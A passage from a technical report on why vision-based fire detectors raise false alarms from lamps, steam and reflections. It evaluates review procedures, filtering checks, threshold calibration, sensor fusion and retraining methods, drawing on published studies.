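A site with many false alarms has an advantage over the viewers of the Wanlong videos, because it can compare cases and run trials. The review has five steps:

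1. Keep the frames from about a minute before each alarm to a minute after it, with the boxes, scores and threshold. The minute before may show what changed, such as a lamp coming on.
2. Have a person judge whether the clip shows fire or smoke, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer. The person should first watch without the boxes, so that these don't influence the judgement, and then note what each box encloses.
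3. Group the false alarms by camera, hour, weather and process state, meaning what the plant was doing at the time.
4. Form a hypothesis about the cue that a trial could prove wrong.
5. Reproduce the suspected cause on purpose, with the sirens and any automatic extinguishing disconnected and the other fire detectors still working.

Grouping can mislead if the reviewer only counts alarms. Suppose a camera over a factory yard gives 120 false smoke alarms in 30 days. The yard lamps were on for 76 of them and off for 44, although they were on for exactly half of the time. The lamps look suspicious until the reviewer also considers a steam vent in the yard:

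| Yard lamps | Steam vent | Hours | False alarms | Per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| On | Closed | 320 | 16 | 5 |
| Off | Open | 20 | 27 | 135 |
| Off | Closed | 340 | 17 | 5 |

The alarm rate is about 30 times as high with the vent open as with it closed, and the lamps make no difference in either case. The lamps seemed to matter because the plant happened to open the vent more often after dark. The hours had to come from the plant's records, because alarm clips do not show how long the lamps were on without an alarm.

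The vent may still not be the cause. Suppose an amber warning beacon flashes whenever the vent opens. The table can't show whether the vapour or the beacon triggers the alarms, because they always occur together. To test this, staff could open the vent ten times with the beacon covered, then run the beacon ten times with the vent closed. If the first set produces nine alarms and the second none, the vapour is enough to trigger the detector and the beacon is not.

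This identifies the object but not which of its features triggers the detector. If the reviewers could not tell the vapour from smoke in a single frame, the detector may not be relying on a spurious cue. The site needs the flame-by-cue test to find out whether the vapour also affects how well the detector detects real fires.

### When a person checks each alarm

Wildfire camera networks in the western United States have people check what the detector finds. These networks look for distant smoke in open country, so their results do not apply directly to industrial sites. *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, describes a case from Arizona's Coconino National Forest. A detector flagged something that resembled smoke, and analysts confirmed it wasn't cloud or dust before alerting the state's forest service and largest electric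 utility. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres (2.8 hectares).

Neal Driscoll, who founded California's network of about 1,240 cameras, told the reporters that human intervention keeps the risk of false positives low. Patrick Roberts of the research organisation RAND said that false alarms can still take up time and attention. Neither gave a rate. A low false-alarm rate among the alerts that reach firefighters would be weak evidence of how well the detector works. If the detector raised 1,000 false alarms and the analysts rejected 990, the fire service would see only ten.

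The networks can also compare their alerts with emergency calls. A meteorologist at the Arizona utility said that the cameras alert the utility about 45 minutes before the first call on average. This average doesn't measure how many fires the cameras miss, because a missed fire has no alert time. The calls don't cover every fire either, since a battalion chief with California's state fire agency recalled a few fires that crews put out without ever receiving a call.

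When the lead is 45 minutes, a short check uses up little of it. Inside a building the lead can be much shorter. In the warehouse video of Zell and colleagues it was under half a minute for both fires, so a 30-second review would have used it all. A site can lose less time by sending a guard to look while the reviewer watches the clip. Round-the-clock checking also costs money. Pano AI, which supplies such cameras, charges around $50,000 per camera a year, which includes fire risk analysis and a centre that operates day and night.

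A reviewer who sees flames will confirm the alarm even if the detector's box is on something else. A review form with separate questions for whether there is a fire and whether the box is on it would record these cases.

### How staff respond to repeated alarms

Repeated false alarms could make staff slower to respond or lead them to turn the system off. An incident in a shopping centre in Chongqing suggests that people turn such systems off easily. The Chinese outlet Jimu News (极目新闻) reported in *重庆一商场演员表演喷火时触发自动灭火装置，工作人员回应* (2026) that a ceiling nozzle with a built-in camera sprayed a performer with water while he was breathing fire on stage on 2 October 2026. An employee told the reporter that nobody had expected the device to be so sensitive. Staff had it switched from automatic to manual mode.

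The flame was real, so this was not a false alarm, and the detector had no apparent fault. Switching to manual was a sensible way to finish the show, but until staff switched the device back, someone would have had to start the water by hand if a fire had broken out. The employee did not say when they switched it back. One anecdote can't show how often industrial operators do the same, or how many false alarms it takes before they do.

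In the earlier example of 720 alarms a day, one person on an eight-hour shift could check 240. To cope with the rest, staff might silence a camera, raise the threshold or dismiss alarms without opening the clips. Each of these would make the problem look smaller and could lead to a missed fire. If the number of alarms falls, the owner therefore needs to know whether the detector improved or someone turned it down.

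A site could log every change to the threshold, the operating mode and the list of silenced cameras. Ideally, each change would expire after a set time unless someone renewed it. The site can also record how long staff take to open each clip, and occasionally add a recording of a fire to check whether they still recognise one after hundreds of false alarms caused by lamps.

### Silent trials, test fires and changes on site

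Before connecting a new camera system to sirens or water, a site can run it silently and record the alarms it would have raised. The existing fire detectors stay in service. If the system also stores scores well below the intended threshold, the owner can calculate how many false alarms other thresholds would have produced. The trial has to cover the conditions that matter. A month in summer will not include the low winter sun or the steam plumes that cold air makes more visible.

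Hong Kong's fire service trialled a different technology, wireless smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, in ten old residential buildings from January to March 2026. 星島頭條's *消防处推旧楼物联网侦测方案 替代传统手动喉辘 安装费大减六成最快一周完工* (2026) reports that the system raised no false alarms while residents cooked and lived as usual, and that it sent alarms to the fire service's control centre during simulated fires.

Three months without a false alarm is a good result, but it is consistent with a wide range of false-alarm rates. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Ten buildings over 90 days make 900 building-days, so the true rate could be as high as one false alarm per 300 building-days, or 12 a day across the roughly 3,600 buildings that qualify for the system. A silent trial with ten cameras over the same period would have the same limit, or a higher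 one if the cameras faced the same lamps and weather, because their results would not be independent.

After the trial, periodic test fires help reveal faults that cause missed fires. A site with 20 cameras that lit one small supervised fire per camera every three months would get 80 tests a year, far more than it would get from accidental fires. But if staff always burn the same pan of fuel in the same place at noon, they will mainly learn whether the equipment still works. Some tests should leave out the cue the detector is suspected of relying on. If it may depend on dark surroundings, for example, the site needs tests in daylight as well as at night. Some tests should also run through the whole alarm system, including the person who checks the clips.

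Sites change between tests. An electrician replaces white lamps with warm ones, a contractor knocks a camera out of position, or a software update alters the exposure. The owner can log planned changes. To catch unreported ones, a program can compare each camera's picture with a reference frame taken at the same time of day and detect shifts in colour, brightness or position.

The detector's scores can also give early warning. Suppose the highest score in each fire-free hour is usually about 0.10 and rises to 0.22 after new lamps are installed. With a threshold of 0.25 there are no false alarms yet, but a slightly brighter reflection could cause one. A fall in the scores is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that a source of false alarms has gone or that dirt on the lens now hides both lamps and flames. Checking the picture will often show which, and if it doesn't, the next test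 fire at that camera should be brought forward.

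## Can checks around the detector stop false triggers without hiding real fires?

Once operators know that a lamp or a steam vent triggers their detector, the quickest fix is usually to add a check that discards some of the detector's boxes. This doesn't require collecting images or retraining the model.

A check that only discards boxes cannot recover a fire that the detector never marked. It can stop a lamp from raising an alarm, but it does nothing for a daylight fire that the detector misses because there is no glow. It can still reduce missed fires indirectly, because a site with fewer false alarms can afford a lower threshold. However, each check also has its own way of hiding a real fire:

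| Check | What it removes | A fire it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Steady lamps and fixed reflections | A smouldering pile that glows but barely moves |
| Exclusion zone | Anything in a marked area, such as a furnace mouth | A fire that starts in that area |
| Persistence | Glints and other brief triggers | A faint fire that the detector marks only now and then |
| Lamp recognition | Boxes on objects that another model identifies as lamps | A fire in a light fitting |
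| Second sensor | Triggers that give off no heat, smoke or gas | A fire whose smoke has not reached the sensor |
| Vision-language model | Scenes that the model judges harmless | Thin, early smoke |

### Motion, zones and persistence

*A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* (2026) describes NexFire Pro, which adds motion, zone and persistence checks to a YOLOv8n detector. The motion check uses the latest 500 frames to learn how each pixel normally looks and marks pixels that differ as changed. It then discards any detection box in which fewer than 15% of the pixels have changed. A flickering flame will often pass this check and a steady lamp will not, but a rotating beacon, a moving headlight or a plume of steam may also pass.

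With eight cameras, NexFire Pro analyses 11 to 13 frames a second from each, so 500 frames cover about 40 seconds. In roughly that time, a steady glow from smouldering material could become part of the learned background.

To avoid losing early smoke, the system lowers the motion check's 15% requirement in some cases. The requirement is multiplied by 0.2 in the top 39% of the frame, by 0.5 when the camera is in near-infrared mode, and by 0.8 for smoke. A fire box near the top of a night picture then needs only 1.5%, or 30 of its 2,000 pixels. The score threshold for fire also drops there, from 0.40 to 0.20. But ceiling lamps are usually near the top of the picture too, so the motion check is weakest where many of them appear.

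An exclusion zone is a polygon that the operator draws on the camera's view. NexFire Pro discards a detection box if its centre lies inside the polygon. If a fire starts in the middle of the zone and spreads evenly, the centre of its box stays inside, so the system could ignore the fire even after it outgrows the zone. A safer rule would discard a box only if at least 90% of its area is inside. For a 200 × 200 pixel zone, the system would then keep the box of a fire centred in the zone once the box exceeded about 211 × 211 pixels.

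The persistence check raises an alarm only when detections have continued for 2 seconds, or 1.2 seconds at night. A gap of more than half a second restarts the count, so a distant flame detected once every 0.6 seconds never raises an alarm, despite 100 detections a minute. With eight cameras, the detector has to miss about six frames in a row to restart the count, but with sixteen, two or three are enough because the system analyses only 5 or 6 frames a second from each camera.

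*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* requires a detection box to fill between 0.3% and 85% of the frame. In a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel image, the lower limit is about 79 × 79 pixels, which would exclude many distant fires. After an alert, the system temporarily suppresses further alerts from the same place. This prevents one lamp from causing repeated alarms, but just after staff dismiss an alarm from that lamp, a fire beside it may not raise a new one.

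The position of a check also matters. Mirrashid and colleagues apply their colour and motion rules before the detector, which saves computing time, but a fire that fails those rules never reaches the detector.

### What the NexFire Pro test found

The NexFire Pro article measured the effect of the checks by adding them one after another, with the same detector and eight test cameras. The false-alarm figures give the share of all alarms that were false, not the share of harmless frames that triggered an alarm.

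| Configuration | False alarms as a share of all alarms | Recall (share of fire and smoke found) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18.3% | 82.1% |
| With motion check | 8.4% | 81.4% |
| With exclusion zones | 6.5% | 81.2% |
| With night-picture enhancement | 6.3% | 84.9% |
| With persistence check (full system) | 6.1% | 85.7% |

If the number of correct alarms stayed the same, false alarms fell from about 22 to 6.5 for every 100 correct ones, a reduction of 71%. That would help a site a great deal, but the low final share of false alarms depends on how many fires were in the test. With the same reduction, the site in the earlier example, with 1,040 false alarms and one fire a year, would still have about 300 false alarms a year, and 99.7% of its alarms would be false.

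The motion and zone checks together lowered recall by 0.9 percentage points, or about nine more misses per 1,000 instances of fire or smoke. Recall varied by about half a point between runs, so the true loss could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. Recall later rose, mostly because contrast was enhanced in dark and near-infrared pictures, which changes the detector's input and can reveal fires it would have missed. The last 0.8 points of the rise, which came with the persistence check, are odd because that check can't find new fires. The system may keep an alarm active through a missed frame and count that frame as detected.

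These figures don't show whether the system missed an entire fire. In the frame-by-frame results, the full system gave neither label to 533 of the 5,766 frames with fire or smoke (9.2%). Those frames might be brief gaps in fires that the system had already reported, or they might include every frame of one small fire. The list of test cameras mentions a fire at only two of the eight, both recordings, so there may have been few separate fires to miss.

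The order in which the checks were added also affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each one. If a steady lamp lies inside an exclusion zone, either the motion check or the exclusion zone would remove it, but the improvement is attributed entirely to the motion check because it was added first. The article claims that removing any one stage makes the false-alarm figure worse by at least 0.2 points, but a test that only adds stages can't show this. Changing the motion setting from 15% to 10% or 20% shifted the false-alarm share by up to 1.5 points, much more than the 0.2 points attributed to the persistence check.

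The findings also call for caution because the article has one author and has not been peer reviewed. Someone had to draw the exclusion zones for the test cameras by hand, so that result depends on how well this person knew where false alarms would occur. The three evaluation runs lasted only 30 minutes each, too short to include many changes in light or weather.

The article's description of its training data is also questionable. Its five sources add up correctly to 14,872 images, and the 8,340 from D-Fire fit within that dataset's total of 21,527. But the article says 2,196 images came from BoWFire, which other researchers usually describe as having 226 full pictures. The extra images might be altered copies or come from another collection. For the 1,412 images from "the FLAME aerial dataset", the article cites a paper whose title describes a detection method using motion analysis rather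 than a dataset. The article also reports splitting the training images by camera, which is hard to do for D-Fire's internet photographs. These problems don't invalidate the comparison between configurations, since every configuration used the same detector, but they make the article a weak basis for predicting results at another site.

### Recognising the lamp

A lamp check uses another model to find lamps and discards any fire detection whose box lies mostly on a lamp. The closest example so far is the network that Galván-Hernández and colleagues trained to find power lines and towers in thermal images. It missed more than a quarter of them, and any structure it misses can still cause a false alarm.

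Suppose the rule discards a fire box if at least 80% of its area lies inside a lamp's box, and the lamp's box measures 40 × 40 pixels. If the light fitting catches fire, the system ignores the flames until their box covers more than 2,000 pixels, or about 45 × 45. That delay may be short, but the model that detects lamps might also mistake a flame for a lamp, especially at night, when both can appear as white blobs. The check also does not discard fire boxes around reflections on floors and walls, because reflections are not lamps.

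A site with fixed cameras could instead use its own records of where the lamps are, and may be able to read from the lighting controls which ones are on. The system could then ignore a steady light at a lamp that is on, but still raise an alarm if light appears there while the circuit is off. There seem to be no published tests that count both the false alarms a lamp check removes and the fires it hides.

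Another option is to rescore every box. Sandireddy describes a small network by Joshi and colleagues that does this using the box's colour, edges and texture, and a measure of the detector's uncertainty. It improved both precision and recall on D-Fire. But if colour is correlated with fire in the network's training images, it can learn the same spurious cue as the detector.

### Choosing a threshold from known fires

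Sandireddy's main proposal changes only the threshold, not the boxes or scores. The site's operators choose what share of fires they are willing to miss, and a set of images known to contain fire or smoke determines the threshold. The method is a form of split conformal prediction, a technique for putting limits on a model's errors.

Let α be the target miss rate and *n* the number of calibration images, all of which show fire or smoke. Sort their scores from lowest to highest as s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The threshold is

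t = s_k, where k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the system raises an alarm for any image that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest calibration image. If a new fire image comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the fifth-lowest calibration score in at most 5 of those places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5% for any detector, however poor its scores.

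The limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets, so a single set with unusually easy fires may produce a threshold that is too high. A stricter version of the method keeps the miss rate below the target with high probability for the set actually used, but it needs more images.

Even the basic version needs more fires than most sites have on record. It takes at least 19 images for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, k is zero and the rule raises an alarm for every image. Extra frames from the same burn don't make up the shortfall, because they are not independent.

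Sandireddy tested the method by splitting D-Fire's test images into random halves 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The ranges below cover two detectors and three ways of combining box scores.

| Target miss rate | Average miss rate | False alarm rate on images without fire or smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8–9.9% | 0.5–1.5% |
| 5% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.2–3.0% |
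| 1% | 0.9–1.0% | 6.7–21.9% |

The false alarm rate rises steeply at the 1% target because some fires in the test received no box and others scored near zero. The threshold therefore has to be very low to catch enough fires. The two highest rates, 19.1% and 21.9%, came from a rule that ignores boxes smaller than 0.1% of the image. Some of those boxes were the only evidence of a distant fire. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* uses a minimum size three times as large.

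The overall target can also hide a weakness in one category. Both detectors met the 5% target overall but missed more than 8% of smoke-only images. A site concerned about smouldering could calibrate on smoke-only images, but this would produce more false alarms.

These results are probably better than a site would get, even with similar scenes. Liu, Khajavi and Jiang (2025) compared D-Fire with *DetectiumFire*, their collection of captioned fire images and videos, and their software flagged 3,201 of D-Fire's 5,822 images with flames as duplicates or near-duplicates. Random halves of D-Fire's test images may therefore share many scenes, which would make the calibration half unusually representative of the other.

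### When the site differs from the calibration images

The guarantee requires new fires to resemble the calibration fires as closely as those resemble each other. A new camera, different lighting or a change in the weather can break this condition. *DetectiumFire* illustrates how much a change of images can affect a detector. A model trained on D-Fire reached an mAP@50 of 71.7% on D-Fire's own images but 48.0% on the paper's new collection. This score counts a box as correct at 50% overlap. The stricter mAP, which also requires closely fitting boxes, fell from 40.3% to 24.9%.

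A correctly calibrated system can miss many more fires at a site where fewer of them show a glow. In the earlier glow-and-flame example, 95% of the fires in the training images had a glow. The model gave a flame without a glow a score of 0.32 and a lamp's glow without a flame a score of 0.68. Calibrating on the 1,000 fire images with a target miss rate of 6% gives a threshold of 0.68, at which the system misses the 5% of fires that have no glow. In a sunlit hall where half of all fires show no glow, the system misses 50% at the same threshold.

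Lowering the threshold to 0.32 would recover most of those fires, but every lamp that scores 0.68 would then raise an alarm. Raising it above 0.68 would stop these false alarms but miss more fires. No threshold can detect the flame and reject the lamp, because the model scores the lamp higher than the flame.

Sandireddy's detectors had the same problem on real images. YOLOv8n's worst false alarms came from scenes of fog, clouds and lamplight, and one of these scored 0.80. Rejecting it would take a threshold above 0.80. The detector missed 5% of fires at a threshold of about 0.28 and 17.3% at 0.5, so above 0.80 it would miss at least 17.3% and probably far more.

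Checks placed after the threshold can also break the guarantee on missed fires. If calibration limits misses to 5% and a motion check then discards some of the fires the detector found, the total can exceed 5%. The site could instead calibrate the detector and checks together on video clips, giving a score of zero to any clip in which the checks discard every box. If the checks discard more fires than the target allows, the threshold falls to zero, which makes the problem obvious.

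### Adding another kind of sensor

A lamp doesn't produce smoke or gas, so requiring a second sensor to agree would remove many false alarms. It would also suppress the alarm for any real fire that either device misses. In the Navy tests of 2004, the video systems detected nearly all of the 20 smouldering fires, but a rule that also required a point system to respond could have detected at most 16, and at most 4 with the weakest point system. For flaming fires, the rule could have detected at most 9 of 13, because the video systems detected no more than that. Accepting an alarm from either device avoids these losses but keeps the false alarms of both.

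Combining scores is a compromise between the two rules. *On the Performance of YOLO and ML/DL Models* (2025), which has not been peer-reviewed, combines a camera with sensors for temperature, humidity, gases and airborne particles. With P_s as the score from the sensors and P_c as the score from the camera, the fused score is

P = P_s^0.55 × P_c^0.45

and the system raises an alarm at 0.65. If a lamp scores 0.9 on the camera but the sensors give only 0.1, the fused score is 0.27 and there is no alarm. But suppose a real fire scores 0.95 on the camera and its smoke has not yet reached the sensors, which give 0.3. The fused score is 0.50, so there is no alarm for the fire either. Even with a camera score of 1, the sensors must reach 0.46. In a high hall, this could cost the site the early warning for which it bought the cameras.

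The article includes an override for flames that are obvious on camera. It raises an alarm if the camera score is at least 0.85 and the sensor score is at least 0.65, even when the fused score is too low to trigger the main rule. But those two scores always give a fused score of at least 0.73, which is enough to trigger the main rule, so the override never adds an alarm.

The final version of the system made no errors in its test, but the test used what the article calls a "synthesized" fusion dataset. The sensor model had also scored perfectly on its own data, in which the fire labels depend on the sensor readings. One of its two most influential inputs was air pressure. A small fire in an open room should barely change the pressure, but weather does, so the model may have learned which readings came from the same recording session. If so, the sensor model also relies on a spurious cue.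 The article treats the importance of pressure as a sign that the model is physically sound.

A network that learns how to combine inputs can also do worse than a model that uses only one of them. Kang (2026), in *Trustworthy Equipment Monitoring via Cascaded Anomaly Detection and Saliency-Guided Inspection*, tested this on factory transport equipment, using eight sensors and a thermal camera to sort its condition into four levels from normal to danger. The F-scores are averages over the four levels.

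| Input | F-score |
|---|---|
| Sensors, simple statistical model | 94.7% |
| Sensors, neural network | 91.2% |
| Thermal pictures alone | 30.0% |
| Sensors and thermal pictures, fused network | 85.4% |
| Same fused network, thermal input set to zero | 90.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two neural networks, where adding the pictures lowered the score by 5.8 points. Kang recovered most of that loss by blanking the pictures, so the fused network had evidently relied on them too much. It gave them 46% of the weight on average, although they were nearly useless for telling the four levels apart.

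This study was about equipment faults, and a camera may be far more informative about fires. Another fusion method in the same study did slightly worse without the pictures. Even so, the study gives good reason to test a fused fire system with each input blanked in turn. If blanking the camera reduces false alarms and loses no test fires, the camera is making the system worse.

### Asking a vision-language model

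A vision-language model answers questions about a picture. When the detector raises an alarm, the system can send the picture to such a model, ask whether anything is burning and discard the alarm if the answer is no. The model may be able to use context that the detector ignores, such as the car around a pair of brake lights. It can still mistake lights for fire, as the Wyze camera did when it reported a neighbour's brake lights as a house fire.

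Liu and colleagues present *DetectiumFire* as useful for filtering alarms, among other things. They trained an existing model, LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, on their captioned images and tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the burning object | 62.7% | 87.4% |
| Describe the surroundings | 71.8% | 89.4% |
| Rate the severity of the fire | 56.1% | 83.8% |

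These are large gains, but none of the tasks measures whether the model can tell a fire from a lamp. Naming the burning object, for instance, assumes that something is burning. The scores also came from another model, GPT-4o, which had drafted the captions that people then corrected to provide the right answers, so it might give higher scores to answers worded like its own.

The severity task is the most relevant to alarms. Its lowest level, "No Risk", includes candles and contained stove fires, so a model that rated severity reliably could help prevent alarms over real but harmless flames, such as a barbecue's. But the accuracy figure doesn't separate harmless flames rated as dangerous, which cause unnecessary alarms, from dangerous fires rated as harmless, which would be hidden. Industrial fires may also be harder for the model, because candles and lighters make up nearly two thirds of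 the collection's 3,374 indoor fire images.

The second model may also miss early smoke. *SmokeBench* (2025) tested multimodal models on wildfire smoke and found them unreliable when the smoke was small or at an early stage. If a detector correctly marks a thin plume and the second model misses it, discarding the alarm hides a fire that the detector alone would have reported.

The collection of Liu and colleagues, which includes about 7,000 images without fire, such as sunsets, fire-like clouds and strong lights in dark places, would allow a more direct test. A tester could run a detector on the whole collection, pass every alarm to the vision-language model, and count how many false alarms and how many real fires the model rejects. A site without such figures for its own cameras could use the model's answers to decide which alarms a person checks first, and let that person decide which to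 dismiss.

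## Can retraining make a detector rely on the fire itself?

Filters and thresholds do not change a detector's scores, so a detector that scores a lamp above a flame will keep doing so. To change the scores, the developer retrains the detector with added or altered images, or with a different training procedure, so that the spurious cue no longer helps the network match the labels.

The obvious images to add are hard negatives from the site, such as frames of the lamps, vents and reflections that have caused false alarms. They are easy to collect because the alarm system has already recorded them. The glow-and-flame example shows how much they help.

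### Adding lamps, and adding fires

In that example, the model learned from 1,000 images with fire, 95% of which had an orange glow, and 1,000 without fire, 5% of which had one. Suppose the developer adds 900 pictures of glowing lamps, so that half of the fire-free images contain a glow. If the developer also adds 900 pictures of fires without a glow, each combination of fire or no fire, with or without a glow, has 950 images. The glow is then equally common in both classes and doesn't help distinguish them, so only the flame shape affects the score.

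The table compares the three training sets at a threshold of 0.5. A glow appears in 40% of fire-free frames in the lamplit hall and is missing from half of the fires in the sunlit hall.

| | Original images | Lamps added | Four groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a glow without a flame shape | 68% | 10% | 10% |
| Score for a flame shape without a glow | 32% | 32% | 90% |
| False alarm rate, lamplit hall | 40% | 4% | 10% |
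| Missed fires, if fires look as in the original images | 5% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Missed fires, sunlit hall | 50% | 55% | 10% |

Adding only images of lamps corrects the score for a lamp but not the score for a flame without a glow, because that score depends on images without a glow and the developer has added none. The model now raises an alarm only when both a flame and a glow are present. The original model would make the same decisions if its threshold were raised to 0.7, so a site could retrain and see its false alarms fall by nine tenths, but raising the threshold would have achieved the same result.

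The retrained model does score the flame above the lamp, so if the site lowers the threshold to 0.3, it makes the same decisions as the balanced model. The original model can't do this at any threshold. After adding negatives, a site should therefore set its threshold again, using fires that include some without the usual cue.

### What balancing costs

The balanced model makes the same decisions as the flame-shape model that the developer discarded. It is right 90% of the time on images like the original ones, down from 95%, but false alarms in the lamplit hall fall from 40% to 10%.

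Which model is better depends on the site. The balanced model gives fewer false alarms wherever a glow appears in more than 10% of fire-free frames, and it misses fewer fires wherever more than 10% of fires with a visible flame lack a glow. In the unlit cable tunnel, where a glow may be the only visible sign of a hidden fire, the balanced model would score that glow at 10% and not raise an alarm. Balancing makes sense only for cues that are uninformative at the site where the detector will be used.

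The 90% is also an assumption. The example leaves the flame feature unchanged, but when a real network can no longer use the glow, training is more likely to teach it what a flame looks like. In the 2019 toy experiment, networks began to use the harder cue once the easy one became unreliable. How much this would improve a fire detector is unknown.

### One lamp or lamps in general

The calculation treats every lamp's glow as the same feature, but the 900 frames all show a single wall lamp. The network can fit these frames more easily by learning to recognise that lamp from its shade, or from the rack next to it, without changing its response to other glows. Once it scores all 900 frames correctly, further training does little to make it learn anything more general, so a newly fitted lamp may still trigger the detector.

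Hard negatives from the site can also introduce a new spurious cue. If none of the site's training images show fire, the network can learn to lower its scores wherever the site's floor and racking appear. The false alarms would stop, but the detector might also miss a real fire there. To prevent this, the training set needs images of fire from the same cameras. These can show small supervised test fires or have flames pasted in. With pasted flames, some fire-free images need similar edits so that the network doesn't learn to rely on signs of editing.

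A detector can still raise false alarms after training on thousands of varied negatives. Sandireddy tested two detectors trained on D-Fire, whose training set has about 7,800 images without fire or smoke, and a bedroom wall lamp was still among the worst false alarms. Mirrashid and colleagues added fire-free images to teach their detector to distinguish fire from the sun and clouds, which gave it 1,876 background examples alongside 3,861 of fire and 4,153 of smoke. The detector still confused the sun and street lights with fire, so they placed another network after it. Neither study includes the same detector trained without negatives, so they don't show how many false alarms the negatives prevented.

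### Changing colour and light

Developers can also alter their existing images with colour jitter, which randomly shifts the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each picture during training. The same flame looks yellower in one round and pinker in the next, so a particular shade of orange becomes a less reliable guide to the label. However, each shift applies to the whole frame, so a lamp in a dark hall is still a bright patch in dark surroundings, and a network can still rely on that contrast. Strong shifts in hue also remove real evidence, since colour helps distinguish a flame from daylight in a doorway.

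Bender and colleagues tested a related method on pictures of subjects other than fire and smoke, using an image generator to make random variants of the training images. Average accuracy rose on two of the five image collections, from 51.1% to 54.9% on one and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the other, and didn't change on the remaining three.

Editing the training images to vary the suspected cue is more promising. The developer can show the detector the same lamp in orange and in white, or the same fire by day and by night, with the same label on both versions. Because the flame-by-cue test uses the same design, the final test needs different scenes from those used in training.

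### Datasets with deliberate triggers

Two recent collections contain many harmless scenes chosen because they resemble fire or smoke. For *Reliable Indoor Fire Detection Using Attention-Based 3D CNNs*, Ali and Ghodrat (2025) gathered 1,108 indoor video clips, half of them with fire. About half of the fire-free clips deliberately show likely causes of false alarms, such as LED lights, television flicker, artificial flames and moving curtains. Their network processes 16 frames at a time, or about one second of video.

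On the test clips, the detector had a reported accuracy of 86.11% and a false alarm rate of 11.63%, and it missed 15.96% of the fires. These figures fit 10 false alarms in 86 harmless clips and 15 misses in 94 clips with fire. With so few clips, the underlying false alarm rate could be between about 6% and 20%. If all ten false alarms came from the deliberate triggers, the rate for those would be about 23%, but the article does not break the errors down.

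Ali and Ghodrat criticise an older dataset for labelling smoke as harmless, yet they counted a clip as fire only if it showed open flames. Their result therefore provides little evidence about smouldering. The clips show homes, and the training and test clips come from the same collection, so it isn't clear how the network would perform in a factory.

In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026) present GWFP, a dataset that includes 6,200 images of fog and "waterdogs", which are natural phenomena shaped like smoke. It also includes 10,060 near-infrared images without fire, the kind of harmless night scene that Nguyễn and Lương's added training pictures lacked. For the main comparison, Hamdan and colleagues trained networks to classify small patches of colour images as fire or no fire, using 26,000 smoke patches, 618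 flame patches and 27,200 negatives. They separated the training and validation images before cutting them into patches, so patches from one frame could not end up in both sets. They then tested the networks on FlameVision, a separate, existing dataset that shows different environments.

| Network | F-score on GWFP | F-score on FlameVision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 63.0% |
| Swin Transformer | 94.5% | 61.2% |
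| ResNet50 | 94.4% | 81.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.9% | 85.2% |
| HTE-ResNet50 (their modified ResNet50) | 95.1% | 86.4% |

The five networks' scores are within about 2 points on GWFP but spread over 25 points on FlameVision. A developer who chose among the unmodified networks by their GWFP scores would pick ResNet18, which did nearly the worst on FlameVision, and reject MobileNetV2, which did best there.

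The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. If the F-score refers to fire, ResNet18's score of 63.0% and its accuracy of 82.3% can both be right only if at most a third of the test images showed fire, but the paper counts 5,000 smoke images among FlameVision's 8,600 (58%). The paper also doesn't compare these networks with ones trained without the look-alike negatives, so the results show how much performance can vary between datasets but not how much the look-alikes help.

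### Changing what training rewards

If the missing groups are hard to collect, the developer can change how the detector is trained on the existing images. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images. The original glow-and-flame set has 2,000 images, and glow is a misleading cue in only 100 of them (50 fires without a glow and 50 harmless scenes with one), so those 100 have little effect on the average.

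Worst-group training, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss of the group that the model handles worst:

minimise over all models: max over groups g of L_g

L_g is the average loss in group g. The rule "glow means fire" is wrong for every image in two of the four groups and for none in the others. The rule "flame shape means fire" is wrong for 10% of each group. If we compare error rates instead of losses, standard training selects the glow rule, because its average error is 5% and the flame rule's is 10%. GroupDRO selects the flame rule, because its error in the worst group is 10% and the glow rule's is 100%. In practice, GroupDRO counts groups more heavily when their loss has been high. It also has to keep the network's weights small and stop training early, because a large network can otherwise memorise the 50 lamps.

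Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network already recognises flames but that its last layer gives too much weight to the glow. The developer freezes the other layers and refits the last one on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. In the example, that group has 50 images, so the set would have 4 × 50 = 200.

Another approach penalises the network for using the wrong part of the picture. A person marks regions that should not matter, such as a lamp, and the training program minimises

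classification loss + λ × importance of the marked regions

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the importance comes from the same kind of calculation as a saliency map. This might work for a lamp some distance from the fire. Like a saliency map, it can't separate a flame's colour from its shape.

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) avoids that problem by looking for the cue in the network's internal features. At a chosen layer, each image becomes a list of numbers, *a*. Let *q* be 1 for images with the cue and 0 for images without it. The direction of the cue is

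v = cov(a, q) ÷ var(q)

which the developer calculates from images of one class only, so that the direction represents the lamp and not the fire. One version, P-ClArC, adds a step that gives every image the same amount of the cue. With *v* scaled to length 1 and *z* as the average features of images without the cue, the step is

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

If an image measures 3.0 along the lamp direction and lamp-free images average 0.4, the step changes the 3.0 to 0.4 and leaves the other directions alone. A second version, RR-ClArC, instead adds a penalty to the loss:

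λ × (∇f · v)²

Here *f* is the network's score and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the features, so the penalty measures how much the score would change if the cue became slightly stronger. Both versions assume that the cue and the real evidence lie in different directions, which is doubtful for a flame and its glow because they nearly always occur together.

### Correcting the model with altered pictures

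Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images. Applied to fire, it would work like this:

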